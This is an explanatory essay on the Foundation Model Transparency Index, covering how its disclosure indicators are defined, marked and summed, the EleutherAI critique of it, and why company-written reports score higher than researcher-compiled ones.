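# Measuring the transparency of AI developers: disclosure checklists, self-assessment and what the scores show

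## What disclosure checklists are and what their scores claim to measure

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a very large and varied body of data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. Examples are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Building one takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, while using one may take only a typed instruction. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues observed in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that this difference has produced a market in which a few companies build the most prominent models and thousands of other companies use them.

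Most people who depend on a foundation model know little about how its developer made it. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the examples of a law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts and needs to know how the supplier stores them, and a personnel department that uses one to screen CVs and needs to know how the supplier checks for bias. The launch post *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, lists the public's broader questions about how companies train and deploy these models, what users do with them, who prepares the training data and how much those workers earn.

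AI companies often decline to disclose details about their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to build it, and how the company constructed its training data. Companies usually say that such information is a trade secret or that publishing it would endanger the public.

A general demand for "transparency" is hard to press against defences like these, because nobody can say exactly when a company has met it. A disclosure checklist replaces the demand with specific questions. Take the worry that developers mistreat the people who write and label training data. The researchers behind the 2023 checklist turned it into seven questions, on whether the company discloses:

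- the stages at which it uses human labour
- who employs the workers
- where they are
- what they earn
- what instructions they receive
- what protections they have
- which third parties helped to develop the model

An indicator is a question of this kind paired with a stated standard. A company gets one point if its disclosures meet the standard and none otherwise.

Developers already had ways of documenting their work, such as the model card, which is published with a model and describes its properties, tests and limits. The developer largely decides what goes into a model card. With a checklist, someone else chooses the questions, which are the same for every company, and readers can see which ones a company left blank.

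### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known checklist for AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. It is a composite index, which combines many small measurements into one figure for something too broad to measure directly, as the United Nations' Human Development Index does for living standards. The researchers score each company from 0 to 100 by checking one of its flagship models against 100 yes-or-no indicators.

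The indicators fall into three domains. The upstream domain covers the data, labour, computing power and energy used to build a model. The model domain covers the model's properties, such as its size, capabilities and risks, and how the developer tested it. The downstream domain covers what happens after release, including how the developer distributes the model, what it forbids users to do and whom the model affects.

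| Edition | Companies scored | Upstream / model / downstream indicators | Who supplied the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 32 / 33 / 35 | The researchers, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 32 / 33 / 35 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 34 / 30 / 36 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The third edition, in which companies averaged 40.69 points, was still the current one when Exame reported on it in October 2026. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the project aims to measure transparency in order to increase it. The researchers therefore want the score both to describe companies accurately and to push them to become more transparent.

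### Who answers and who marks

People often call any exercise of this kind "self-assessment", although the company's part in it can range from almost nothing to everything.

In 2023, researchers at the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scored companies on information they found in public sources using a fixed protocol, not on answers from the companies. Two researchers independently scored every indicator. The companies saw their draft scores before publication and could dispute them, and eight of the ten did.

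In 2024, instead of searching for the information themselves, the researchers asked each company to write a report addressing all 100 indicators. They still scored the companies themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives practical reasons for the change: a search can miss information scattered across the internet, a direct answer is clearer than an oblique passage in another document, and searching had taken a great deal of work. The new method also let companies include facts they had never made public. Because the researchers then published the reports, taking part could itself make a company more transparent. Most companies in the 2025 edition followed the same procedure, and the researchers searched for information about those that sent no report.

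In self-scoring, the company answers the checklist and also decides whether its answers are good enough. The FMTI has never worked this way, but its later editions are easy to mistake for self-scoring because the company writes the answers. An outside marker still scores them, and can refuse the point for a vague answer and hold every company to the same reading of the question. A company that marks itself doesn't have to do either. Under both arrangements, the information comes from the company, and a marker who has only the company's report cannot tell whether it is correct.

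### Transparency, openness and good conduct

Transparency here means public access to information about a developer and its models. Openness means public access to the model itself, or at least to its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms in this way, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) applies openness to models and transparency to companies.

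A developer can release a model's weights and still score low on transparency. People who download the weights of Qwen 3, the flagship model of the Chinese company Alibaba, get no account of the text it was trained on. Alibaba scored 26 in 2025, while Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses and doesn't release its flagship model's weights, scored 72.

The FMTI covers what companies disclose about their practices. Some researchers also use "transparency" to mean efforts to explain why a model produced a particular answer, which the FMTI does not cover.

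A high score doesn't show that a developer behaves well, either. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with wages. Under their 2023 rules, a developer that pays its data workers one cent an hour and publishes the fact gets the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour and doesn't disclose it gets nothing. The rule is reasonable for an index that measures disclosure rather than responsibility. It spares the researchers from having to decide what a fair wage would be, but it also means that the point is not evidence of fair treatment.

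Other rankings judge conduct. The Future of Life Institute, an American think-tank concerned with AI safety, had seven researchers and governance experts grade nine companies for a July 2026 report, using public data and information from the companies, according to The Straits Times article *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Information sharing was only one of the six categories, which also included risk assessment and current harms. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. A reader who wants to know whether a company is careful needs this kind of judgement, even though people may disagree about the standards.

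### Three questions to ask of any point

Even if a score measures only disclosure, some points are worth more than others. To judge a point's worth, it helps to ask whether the developer disclosed something, whether it is true, and whether anyone can use it.

A hypothetical company, Harrow AI, must name the five largest publicly available datasets, by volume, that it acquired to build its model. The 2025 FMTI contains a similar question. Harrow's report lists, in order, a filtered web crawl, a code repository, a collection of scientific articles, an online encyclopaedia and a set of out-of-copyright books.

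Harrow has disclosed a ranked list of five kinds of source, which the public did not have before the report came out. A lenient marker could award the point based on the wording of the question.

Suppose Harrow's engineers also downloaded an archive of pirated novels bigger than the encyclopaedia and the old books together. The list would then be false, though nobody at Harrow necessarily lied. The employee who filled in the report may never have spoken to the engineers who gathered the data. The marker would see the same five items and make the same decision whether the list was true or false.

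The list would be of little use even if it were accurate. "A filtered crawl of the web" could describe many different collections, depending on who crawled the web, when, and what the filters removed. A journalist cannot tell from this description whether her articles are in the training data. A scientist cannot check whether the data included the questions Harrow later used to test its model, and a business customer cannot estimate the legal risk of building a product on the model.

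An FMTI point mainly concerns the first of the three questions. Wan and colleagues describe five steps: design the indicators, choose the companies, gather information, score it, and discuss the results with the companies. None of these steps is an independent audit, in which someone who did not make a claim, and does not depend on whoever did, checks it against evidence. Disclosure still makes such a check easier, because evidence from a court case, a leak or an experiment can contradict a list that Harrow has published but not a refusal to answer.

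Wan and colleagues concede that past editions of their index, the FMTI, gave points for disclosures that helped nobody, such as the statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". For 2025 they required each company to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behaviour.

A stricter standard does not entirely settle the matter, because usefulness depends on the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should begin with the decisions its readers have to make. Investors decide where to put money, governments what to regulate, and civil society groups what to campaign for. Technical benchmark results may help a researcher or a customer but mean almost nothing to an investor. Both writers have an interest in the subject, since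 Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients. Their point still holds. Whether Harrow's list is usable depends on who is reading it and for what purpose, but a yes-or-no indicator has to set one threshold for everybody.

### Why measure at all

Given these limits, the case for scoring companies depends on how the scores can be used, such as to compare what companies disclose. In 2023 the highest-scoring company satisfied 54 indicators, but 82 were satisfied by at least one company. A company can less easily claim that a disclosure is impossible when a competitor has already made it, although the same disclosure may be harder for some businesses than for others.

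Bommasani and colleagues also expected in 2024 that the FMTI would help journalists, policymakers, investors and customers push companies to disclose more. One of the two precedents they cited was an index that ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on their privacy and free expression policies. Kogen studied that index in 2022, reading its internal documents and interviewing people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that it had clearly influenced companies. That evidence relies heavily on participants' own accounts, and the FMTI researchers acknowledge that the causes of a change in corporate behaviour are notoriously hard to establish.

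The second precedent comes closer to a controlled comparison. A 2017 audit of three face recognition systems found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini found that all three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while two systems left out of the first audit had gaps as large as the original ones. This suggests that measurement can change what companies do. However, these audits measured product performance, which auditors could test for themselves, and a disclosure score isn't based on such a test.

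A third benefit is that a checklist can prompt companies to consider what to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues suspected in 2023 that companies had left some information unpublished only because nobody there had considered whether to publish it. Staff who work on ethics and safety could take the checklist to their managers as a ready-made list of targets, with an argument for each.

Scoring companies on disclosure assumes that more disclosure is worth having. The FMTI's advice to policymakers cautions that "Transparency is not an end in itself" and predicts that most of the benefit will come from changes in how companies behave. Those changes require somebody to read a disclosure, object to what it reveals and have the power to make the company respond. Publishing a wage of one cent an hour, for example, helps the workers only if all of that happens.

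Disclosure can also do harm. Companies may use it to look responsible and so avoid closer scrutiny, which critics call transparency-washing. They may offer it to governments as an easy substitute for rules on pay or on risky uses. Once a score matters, companies may also learn to collect points without telling the public much. The index's creators acknowledged this danger, and the research group EleutherAI criticized the first edition for it.

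The creators respond that information is still a precondition for change, because the public cannot object to a wage it has never heard of. That is persuasive, but companies can disclose information for years without anything changing as a result. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warned that companies might publish more about their effects on workers and the environment without raising pay or cutting emissions, and they advised governments to consider measures beyond disclosure.

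## How indicators are written and added up

Anthropic's 2025 score of 46 is the sum of 100 yes-or-no decisions, each based on a written rule. The FMTI researchers drew up their first list of indicators in 2023 from the existing literature on AI transparency and used it again in 2024. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept nine indicators unchanged, made 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones, so a company's score can change between editions even if what it publishes stays the same.

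### From a concept to a point

The idea behind the capabilities indicator is that people who depend on a model should know what its developer built it to do. To mark a company on this, the researchers write a short name, a definition in the form of a question, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of an answer that would pass. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, publishes all four alongside each company's answer. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which covers the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the entry comes to this:

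| Part | Content for this indicator |
|---|---|
| Name | Capabilities taxonomy |
| Definition | Does the company disclose the specific capabilities or tasks it optimised for during post-training? |
| Notes | The company must list them, in whatever terminology it prefers, even if some are missing from the finished model |
| Example answer | Coding, accurate retrieval of information, languages other than English, and use of tools |

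The threshold for earning a point is set in an indicator's notes. In 2023 and 2024, "text generation" could earn a point under notes that required only "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Companies must now disclose which capabilities they trained the model for, which outsiders cannot learn just by trying it. Seven of the 13 companies did so. The others tended to list things their models do well without saying whether they had trained for them.

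Even the stricter rule leaves a good deal to the marker's judgment. DeepSeek earned the point for a passage in its research paper on R1, its flagship model. The passage describes how a sibling model, R1-Zero, turned out to check its own work, reflect and write out long chains of reasoning. It then describes stages of R1's training that aimed to improve reasoning and match human preferences. A reader can extract some training goals from this, but it is far from the itemised list in the example answer.

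The 2025 notes also keep the old wording for the neighboring indicator, on testing capabilities. A company still passes with any clear but possibly incomplete evaluation, and 12 of the 13 companies did.

### Where the threshold falls

Many of the 2025 thresholds are numerical. A company must give the size of its training data to one significant figure. It must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the text, with proportions to two significant figures, and name any country where at least a quarter of the data workers live. These rules are easier to apply consistently than a rule about clarity, but a company that just misses a threshold gets the same zero as one that discloses nothing.

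The indicator for basic model properties awards one point only if a developer discloses all five of these facts: the kinds of input the model takes, the kinds of output it produces, its size, its components and its architecture, meaning its overall structure. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic disclosed the inputs and outputs but withheld the rest as proprietary, and scored zero. The company objected that it should either get the point or have the indicator split into its parts. Splitting it would have recorded Anthropic's partial answer more accurately, but it would also have given basic properties more weight in the total score by making them worth five points instead of one.

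DeepSeek similarly lost a point on cost. It published an estimate of $5.576 million for training V3, the model from which it developed R1, and $294,000 for the further work on R1. The markers refused the point because these figures covered only computing, not other costs such as staff and data. IBM received the point for a rough breakdown of a $10 million total. The distinction is reasonable because the question was about the whole cost. But DeepSeek gets the same score on this question as a developer that published no figure, even though it told readers far more.

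Markers sometimes complete an answer for a company. DeepSeek had to state how long training took, and the markers gave it the point after working out a total of 67 days from figures in two of its papers. It also had to state how much computation the training used, normally counted in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The markers noted that they could estimate this from DeepSeek's published chip hours, but gave no point because the company had not reported it directly. The two cases differ because the estimate would have needed an assumption about how much work each chip did per hour. Still, the notes allow companies to report estimates, so DeepSeek could have earned the point by publishing the same one itself.

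Elsewhere the markers were lenient. The notes on product roadmaps require a plan with approximate dates or version milestones, but DeepSeek passed with an announcement in which it told users to look forward to "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features" without giving a date.

Wan and colleagues also deliberately made some questions easier. Earlier editions had asked about every source of data, and on several subjects companies had disclosed nothing. After discussions with companies, the researchers now ask only for the five largest sources and let companies choose how to rank them. But they made one rule stricter. A company must now release both its code and its prompts (the instructions it gave the model) before it can say that outsiders can repeat its evaluation.

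### Points for having nothing to disclose

A company can earn some points by stating that it does not engage in the practice an indicator covers. In 2024 several companies stated that they had used no human labour to create training data, and one such statement could count towards several of the seven labour questions. Wan and colleagues list these statements among the main kinds of new information that companies released that year.

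The 2025 notes extend this principle to roughly a third of the 100 indicators. On these, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the practice, lacks the information, or is not legally free to share it. About 20 of them are among the 36 downstream indicators and only about five are among the 34 upstream ones. A company willing to answer every question, even if only to admit that it has no policy, can therefore earn downstream points much more easily than upstream points.

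There is a good argument for giving the point to a company that says it has no whistleblower policy. Its employees and regulators can act on that information, and others can hold the company to its statement. If the researchers gave the point only to companies that had such a policy, they would be scoring conduct rather than transparency.

The scoring can produce odd results, though. Four indicators ask for the steps a company takes during post-training to reduce a model's risks, which risks they address, how well they work, and whether outsiders can repeat the tests. A company can earn all four points by reporting that it takes no such steps. DeepSeek reported that it used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for preferred responses, to make R1 less harmful, but it earned only one of the four points. No company earned the points by reporting no steps in 2025, and none earned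 the point for repeatable tests.

Another rule covers information that someone else holds. A developer that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity a training run used. Wan and colleagues now give the point if the company says what it doesn't know and names the supplier that does. They generally also give the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the company is clear about the contract.

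Whether a company earns a point can depend on the reason it gives for withholding information. Anthropic would not say how it pays the owners of data it licenses, because it considered the information proprietary. The marker refused the point, explaining that Anthropic had not claimed that a contract prevented disclosure. If Anthropic had cited a contract, the public would have learned why the company could not disclose the payments, but nothing more about the payments themselves. That reason would be of some use to a regulator, but less than the payment terms.

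The rule on data workers is harder to defend. To earn the point, a company must disclose these workers' pay, location and protections, or disclose that it does not know how they are treated. Anthropic had published wellbeing standards for the firms that supply its crowd workers, but not the workers' pay, and did not earn the point. A company that had never looked into how its data workers were treated could have earned it by saying so.

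These rules may also account for some high scores. The company Writer earned all five points for usage data in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, and that Writer and IBM said they lacked usage information from the businesses that deploy their models. Writer therefore seems to have earned at least some of its points by stating clearly what it doesn't know.

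### How the number of questions becomes a weight

The total is a plain sum. If x₁ is 1 when a company satisfies the first indicator and 0 when it does not, and so on down the list, the score is

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

Nothing in this formula looks like a weight, but it contains one for every subject. Suppose the checklist has n questions on a subject and a company satisfies a share p of them. The subject then adds n × p points to the total, so the whole score can also be written

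S = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

with one term for each subject. The number of questions is the weight. The 2025 edition has nine indicators on computing power and four on capabilities, so complete openness about computing is worth more than twice as much as complete openness about capabilities.

Editing the list changes the weights, even unintentionally. Data labour accounted for seven indicators in 2023. In 2025 three indicators deal with data that people create for the model, and one of them covers pay, location and protections together. A company can now score at most three points for being open about its data workers, down from seven.

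Unequal disclosures also earn equal points. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, and one for publishing the full cost of its model, which only IBM and Writer did. Four indicators were satisfied by every company, so they do not help tell the companies apart, but they make up more than a quarter of the 14 points that xAI and Midjourney each received.

Equal weighting makes the total easy for anyone to check. Counting training data three times as much as terms of use might better reflect what many readers care about, but the researchers would have to justify that ratio, and companies would have a reason to lobby over it. Because the researchers publish the mark for every indicator, readers who disagree with equal weighting can apply their own weights.

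### A worked example: Anthropic and DeepSeek

Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek submitted a report in 2025, so the researchers compiled an initial report for each. In the totals published by Bommasani and colleagues, Anthropic finished with 46 points and DeepSeek with 32.

DeepSeek nevertheless disclosed more about how it built its model. It satisfied four of the nine indicators on computing power, while Anthropic satisfied none. DeepSeek also earned one of the five points on the properties of the training data, for disclosing how much data it used, and Anthropic earned none. Anthropic earned three points on how it acquired data, and DeepSeek earned two. Anthropic's overall lead came mostly from the downstream domain, where it earned all 14 points for its policies on model behaviour and acceptable use and for its protections against misuse of products built on the model. DeepSeek earned six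 of those points.

To change the importance of the domains, first divide each company's points by the number available in that domain, then multiply by the chosen weight. If U, M and D are a company's upstream, model and downstream points, the new score is

100 × (a × U/34 + b × M/30 + c × D/36)

where a, b and c are the weights and add up to 1. The published index corresponds to weights of 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36.

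| | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream points (of 34) | 3 | 11 |
| Model points (of 30) | 17 | 14 |
| Downstream points (of 36) | 26 | 7 |
| Published total | 46 | 32 |
| Score with the three domains weighted equally | 45.9 | 32.8 |
| Score with upstream at 60%, the others at 20% each | 31.1 | 32.6 |
| Score with upstream and model indicators only | 31.3 | 39.1 |

Giving upstream 60% of the weight, a large change to the weighting, puts DeepSeek narrowly ahead of Anthropic. If the other two domains share the remainder equally, DeepSeek overtakes Anthropic only when upstream counts for more than about 57%, so Anthropic stays ahead under a wide range of opinions about how much training data and computing should matter.

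Removing the downstream domain puts DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic, by 25 points to 20 on the remaining 64 indicators, with every point weighted equally. A reader who wants to know how a company made its model, and doesn't care about its usage policies, could reasonably leave that domain out.

### The EleutherAI critique

People already disagreed about whether questions about products and policies belong in a transparency score in October 2023, when the first edition came out. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published a long critique on the blog of EleutherAI, which releases open language models. An earlier version, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), appeared in Lambert's newsletter.

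They mainly objected that the FMTI measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They argued that a model is a research artefact that people can describe in a paper and release for download, whereas a hosted service is a product that a company runs on its own computers, with terms of service, user accounts and appeals. In their view, the index treated models as if they were hosted services. They calculated that a project focused on opening its data, model and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30%.

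The critics' best example was GPT-4. They said OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it built the model, yet GPT-4 received half the points for methods and basic properties and 48 overall. Researchers judging it by their own standards would have given it zero.

The disagreement is partly about the word "transparency", which the critics use for much of what Wan and colleagues call openness, together with enough documentation for others to repeat the work. Customers may also want information that weights and training code don't provide, such as what happens to deleted conversations. But the GPT-4 example supports the critics' objection under either definition. A score of 48 suggests that a company is about half open, and few readers would guess from it how little OpenAI had revealed about how it built the model.

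The critics also objected to questions that made no sense for some developers. Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model built by an international research collaboration called BigScience. The index listed it under Hugging Face, a company that took part. Anyone can download BLOOM-Z and run it without telling its makers, so Hugging Face cannot know how many people the model affects or which industries use it. Monitoring those users would be a breach of trust, if it were possible at all. By the critics' count, more than ten questions did not apply to BLOOM-Z or to any other research model with a permissive licence. They also said the index should have given BLOOM-Z at least seven more points for restrictions set out in its licence.

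Critics also argued that without a model's weights and training data, outsiders have to take much of what its developer says on trust. In 2023, only one indicator could be satisfied solely by releasing the weights, and two more concerned access to the training data. In the critics' view, the two most fundamental questions about a model's transparency were therefore worth three points out of 100.

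They also objected to how the indicators were added up. Some sets of indicators were levels of a single question, such as whether a company had tested for unintended harms and whether outsiders could repeat the test. Counting them separately gave those subjects extra weight that the index's creators had not discussed.

### BLOOM-Z at 85%

To show how much this affected scores, the critics rescored BLOOM-Z and gave it 85%. The highest score in the published index was 54%.

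Their strongest corrections are factual. The markers had recorded that BLOOM-Z's developers did not disclose who owned the computers they used, although the project's paper included this information. The markers also gave no credit for details of the data that the model's documentation linked to. Such errors are easy to verify and hard to excuse. Other corrections depend on accepting the critics' view of how to score questions that don't apply, or of how much a licence specifies about acceptable use. A reader can accept all the factual corrections and still think 85% is too high.

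The critics who gave BLOOM-Z 85% were also connected to the project. They disclosed that they had worked on it or belonged to institutions that had, and three of the 19 authors on the model's paper came from EleutherAI. They published their marks in a spreadsheet so others could examine each change. The earlier version of their critique gave BLOOM-Z 87% and overlooked that the index did award a point for releasing weights. The later version acknowledges the mistake.

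### The replies, and what changed in 2025

The critics quoted two replies from the index's creators. The first was that a developer that releases its model's weights can score on six indicators, including those for a change log and a version-naming protocol. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six, though OpenAI had not released its weights. The second was that the creators would award points on user data to a developer that disclosed it did not store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about. Lambert added that Shayne Longpre, one of the creators, had acknowledged in private that the method had flaws, and that the team had preferred to act on transparency despite them.

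The 2025 indicators deal with most of the complaints about inapplicable questions. Smaller developers who rent computers, which critics said may be unable to report their energy use, can now name the supplier instead. Critics also said that reliable detectors for machine-written text did not exist, and a company can now earn the point for detectors by stating that it has none. A developer that places no restrictions on users can say so and receive credit. Developers must still make an explicit statement in each case, so the creators have kept the principle they defended in 2023 but made it easier to satisfy.

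Research projects such as BLOOM-Z no longer face the problem, because Wan and colleagues score only companies, reasoning that the practices of non-profit and academic developers naturally differ. This removes the unfairness but leaves open how to score such projects. It also partly accepts the critics' argument that if the index was meant to evaluate companies' services, it should say so. Wan and colleagues now describe the index as measuring the transparency of AI companies, and they added questions about internal organisation, future plans and oversight.

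The researchers also removed some of the duplication by merging the old indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one group with a single set of evaluations. Other chains of related questions remain, including the four on reducing risks. The researchers also report how often markers disagreed and how much scores changed after companies responded, which critics had wanted the index to take into account.

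The scoring of weights and data has changed little. Releasing the weights still directly earns one point, although DeepSeek's release also helped it earn points for describing the model's architecture and numerical precision. Two indicators still concern access to training data or the ability to reconstruct it, and a company can satisfy both without publishing the data. A new point for code brings the total for weights, data and code to four.

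The criticism about product documentation also still applies. OpenAI scored 35 in 2025 for its model o3. It earned no points for basic information about the model and no more than three of the 34 upstream points, so at least 32 of its 35 points came from the other two domains. For readers who want to know how OpenAI made o3, the upstream score is more useful than the total.

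## Who fills in the checklist and who marks it

OpenAI's 2025 score of 35 is based on a report the company wrote itself, while Anthropic's 46 is based on one the FMTI researchers compiled. Both scores appear in the same ranking, although a company that writes its own report can include facts that no outsider could find.

### From invitation to publication

The 2025 edition took a year to produce. The researchers drafted the indicators between January and March, and outside reviewers and the index's advisory board commented on them. In late April they invited 23 companies to take part. Seven (30%) agreed, compared with 74% in 2024, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

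Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, and several others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons but don't name the companies. One did not see itself as an AI developer, one was too busy, and one thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. The results cast doubt on that last reason, since the three highest scorers of 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

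The researchers scored six of the companies that had refused to send anything. They chose Anthropic and xAI for their advanced models, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe and Midjourney to represent image generation. They did not score Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia.

Each participating company then nominated its flagship model. It was supposed to consider the resources it had spent, the model's capabilities and the model's effect on society. The researchers cannot check this choice from outside, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a company might nominate its most transparent model instead of its most important one. The choice can affect the score considerably. In 2024 Mistral nominated Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, and scored 55. In 2025 Mistral sent no report, and the researchers assessed Medium 3, whose weights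 the company doesn't release. Mistral's score fell to 18. The indicators had also changed, so the choice of model accounts for only part of the fall.

Companies had four weeks to answer all 100 indicators, with up to two more on request. A large company may need all of that time because lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives each have to approve a disclosure. Companies told the researchers in 2024 that coordinating these approvals was a serious obstacle. The 2025 reporting template was the first to include an example of a passing answer to every question. IBM followed the format of those examples in almost all of its answers and scored 95.

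For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators. They ignored press coverage so each score would depend only on what the company had published. A Chinese-speaking member of the team went through the material on Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Two members of the team then marked every answer independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. In August the team sent draft marks to all 13 companies, including those that had not taken part. In the response phase that followed, companies could contest marks or disclose more. Once the marks were final, the companies checked their reports before publication.

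Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes each answer with the markers' reasoning. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google says that a link in the Gemini app's settings leads to its privacy pages. The markers note that Google has described how users of its various products learn that it trains on their data.

The 2025 paper by Wan and colleagues gives Anthropic's total as 46 in some places and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. Only the higher figures produce the published mean of 40.69, so the lower ones may be left over from an earlier draft.

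### What a company adds by writing its own report

The 2024 edition offers the best evidence on this because it used the same indicators and marking standards as the 2023 edition. The 14 companies each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures earned an average of 14.2 points, because some did not meet the marking standard.

Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 43.7 instead of 57.9, compared with 37 in 2023. So roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise came from facts that companies released during the exercise. The estimate is rough because the two editions covered different sets of companies and several companies had moved on to new models.

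The gains varied widely. About half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha came from new information. Writer, for instance, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days and used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn its detector for machine-written text because the detector was inaccurate, and its score rose by one point.

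A company can also lose points by writing its own report. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found a passage that satisfied an indicator even though the company did not think it had disclosed enough. In 2024 they accepted the companies' answers and gave a zero wherever a company did not claim disclosure. They assumed that companies know their own documents best, which the 2023 cases give some reason to doubt.

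When researchers write the report, the opposite problem arises, because nobody is there to clear up ambiguities. Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic has several examples. Anthropic's system card, the document it published with the model, mentioned several methods of cleaning and filtering data, "including deduplication and classification". The markers refused the point partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. The system card also said that Anthropic trained on data from users who had opted in, but the markers could not tell which products this covered. Anthropic had once published its instructions to the people who rated its models' answers, but the markers did not know whether it still used them.

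An Anthropic employee might have settled any of these with one sentence. The report on DeepSeek has a similar difficulty. Stanford CRFM answered the question of how DeepSeek acquires data with two quotations, and DeepSeek got no point. In one, the company says it trained its base model only on web pages and e-books. In the other, it describes licensing datasets from other firms.

The researchers drafted the report, and Anthropic amended it after seeing the draft and exchanging many messages with them. The published version includes Anthropic's own replies. For 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information is proprietary. On licensed data, it added that naming its sources would not necessarily make its development more responsible.

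Searching for answers measures what a determined outsider can find, which differs slightly from what a company will report when asked. Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2024 whether information that a systematic search misses should count as public. Such information plainly wasn't public the year before, but it becomes public once the researchers publish the company's report.

### Why company-prepared reports score higher

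In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports scored more than twice as much, on average, as those that did not.

| Who wrote the report | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54.1 | 41 |
| The researchers | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25.0 | 22 |

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies that write their own reports score higher. One is that these companies can disclose information that was not public before, as they did in 2024. The other is that companies that agree to take part may be more open to begin with, and would have scored higher whoever wrote the report.

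The pattern across the three domains fits the first explanation. On about 20 of the upstream indicators (59%), only companies that wrote their own reports earned points. The same was true of about 5 model indicators (17%) and 8 downstream ones (22%). Upstream facts are the hardest for an outsider to find. For example, an outsider is unlikely to come across a chart of the teams that build a model, and the three companies that disclosed one had all written their own reports. But a company determined to keep its training data secret also has less reason to take part in a transparency index, so the second explanation could also account for the pattern.

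To separate the two, Wan and colleagues picked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, so it should not matter who writes the report. These cover the model's weights, the code for training it, a change log, terms of use, guidance on responsible use, and access to the intermediate text that some models produce before their final answer. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. By this measure, the companies that took part were already somewhat more open.

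The difference of 1.1 points out of 6 is equivalent to about 18 points out of 100, which would account for 18 points of the 29-point gap. Alternatively, since 3.5 is 76% of 4.6, the other companies could be expected to score 76% of 54, or 41, which would account for 13 points. Either way, roughly half of the gap would remain if the researchers had written every report.

This estimate is fragile. Every company earned the points for a change log and terms of use, five earned the point for weights, and only IBM earned the point for code. The two averages imply that the seven companies with their own reports earned all 14 available points for guidance and intermediate text, while the other six earned 7 out of 12. Most of the difference therefore comes from five missing points on two indicators, and there is no strong reason to think that those two are typical of the other 98.

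Anthropic's score helps test both explanations. With 46 points it beat Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all of which wrote their own reports. DeepSeek also finished a point ahead of Meta. Evidently a company can do fairly well on what it has already published, and writing a report does not help much if the company declines to answer. Amazon states in its report that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google does the same for 30. The average for company-prepared reports is high largely because of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, and the other four companies in that group averaged 36.5.

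However, Anthropic and DeepSeek are also the only two companies that sent no report but did respond to their draft marks. They averaged 39, while the four that neither sent a report nor responded averaged 18. Anthropic scored 51 in 2024, when it wrote its own report, but the questions were different that year. Companies that have more contact with the researchers seem to score higher, but that could be because contact leads companies to disclose more or because open companies are more willing to talk.

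Both explanations are probably right, but 13 companies are too few to show how much each one contributes. Comparisons within each group are safer than comparisons between the groups, especially on upstream questions. Meta's five-point lead over Alibaba, for instance, may exist only because Meta wrote its own report.

### What an AI agent found that people missed

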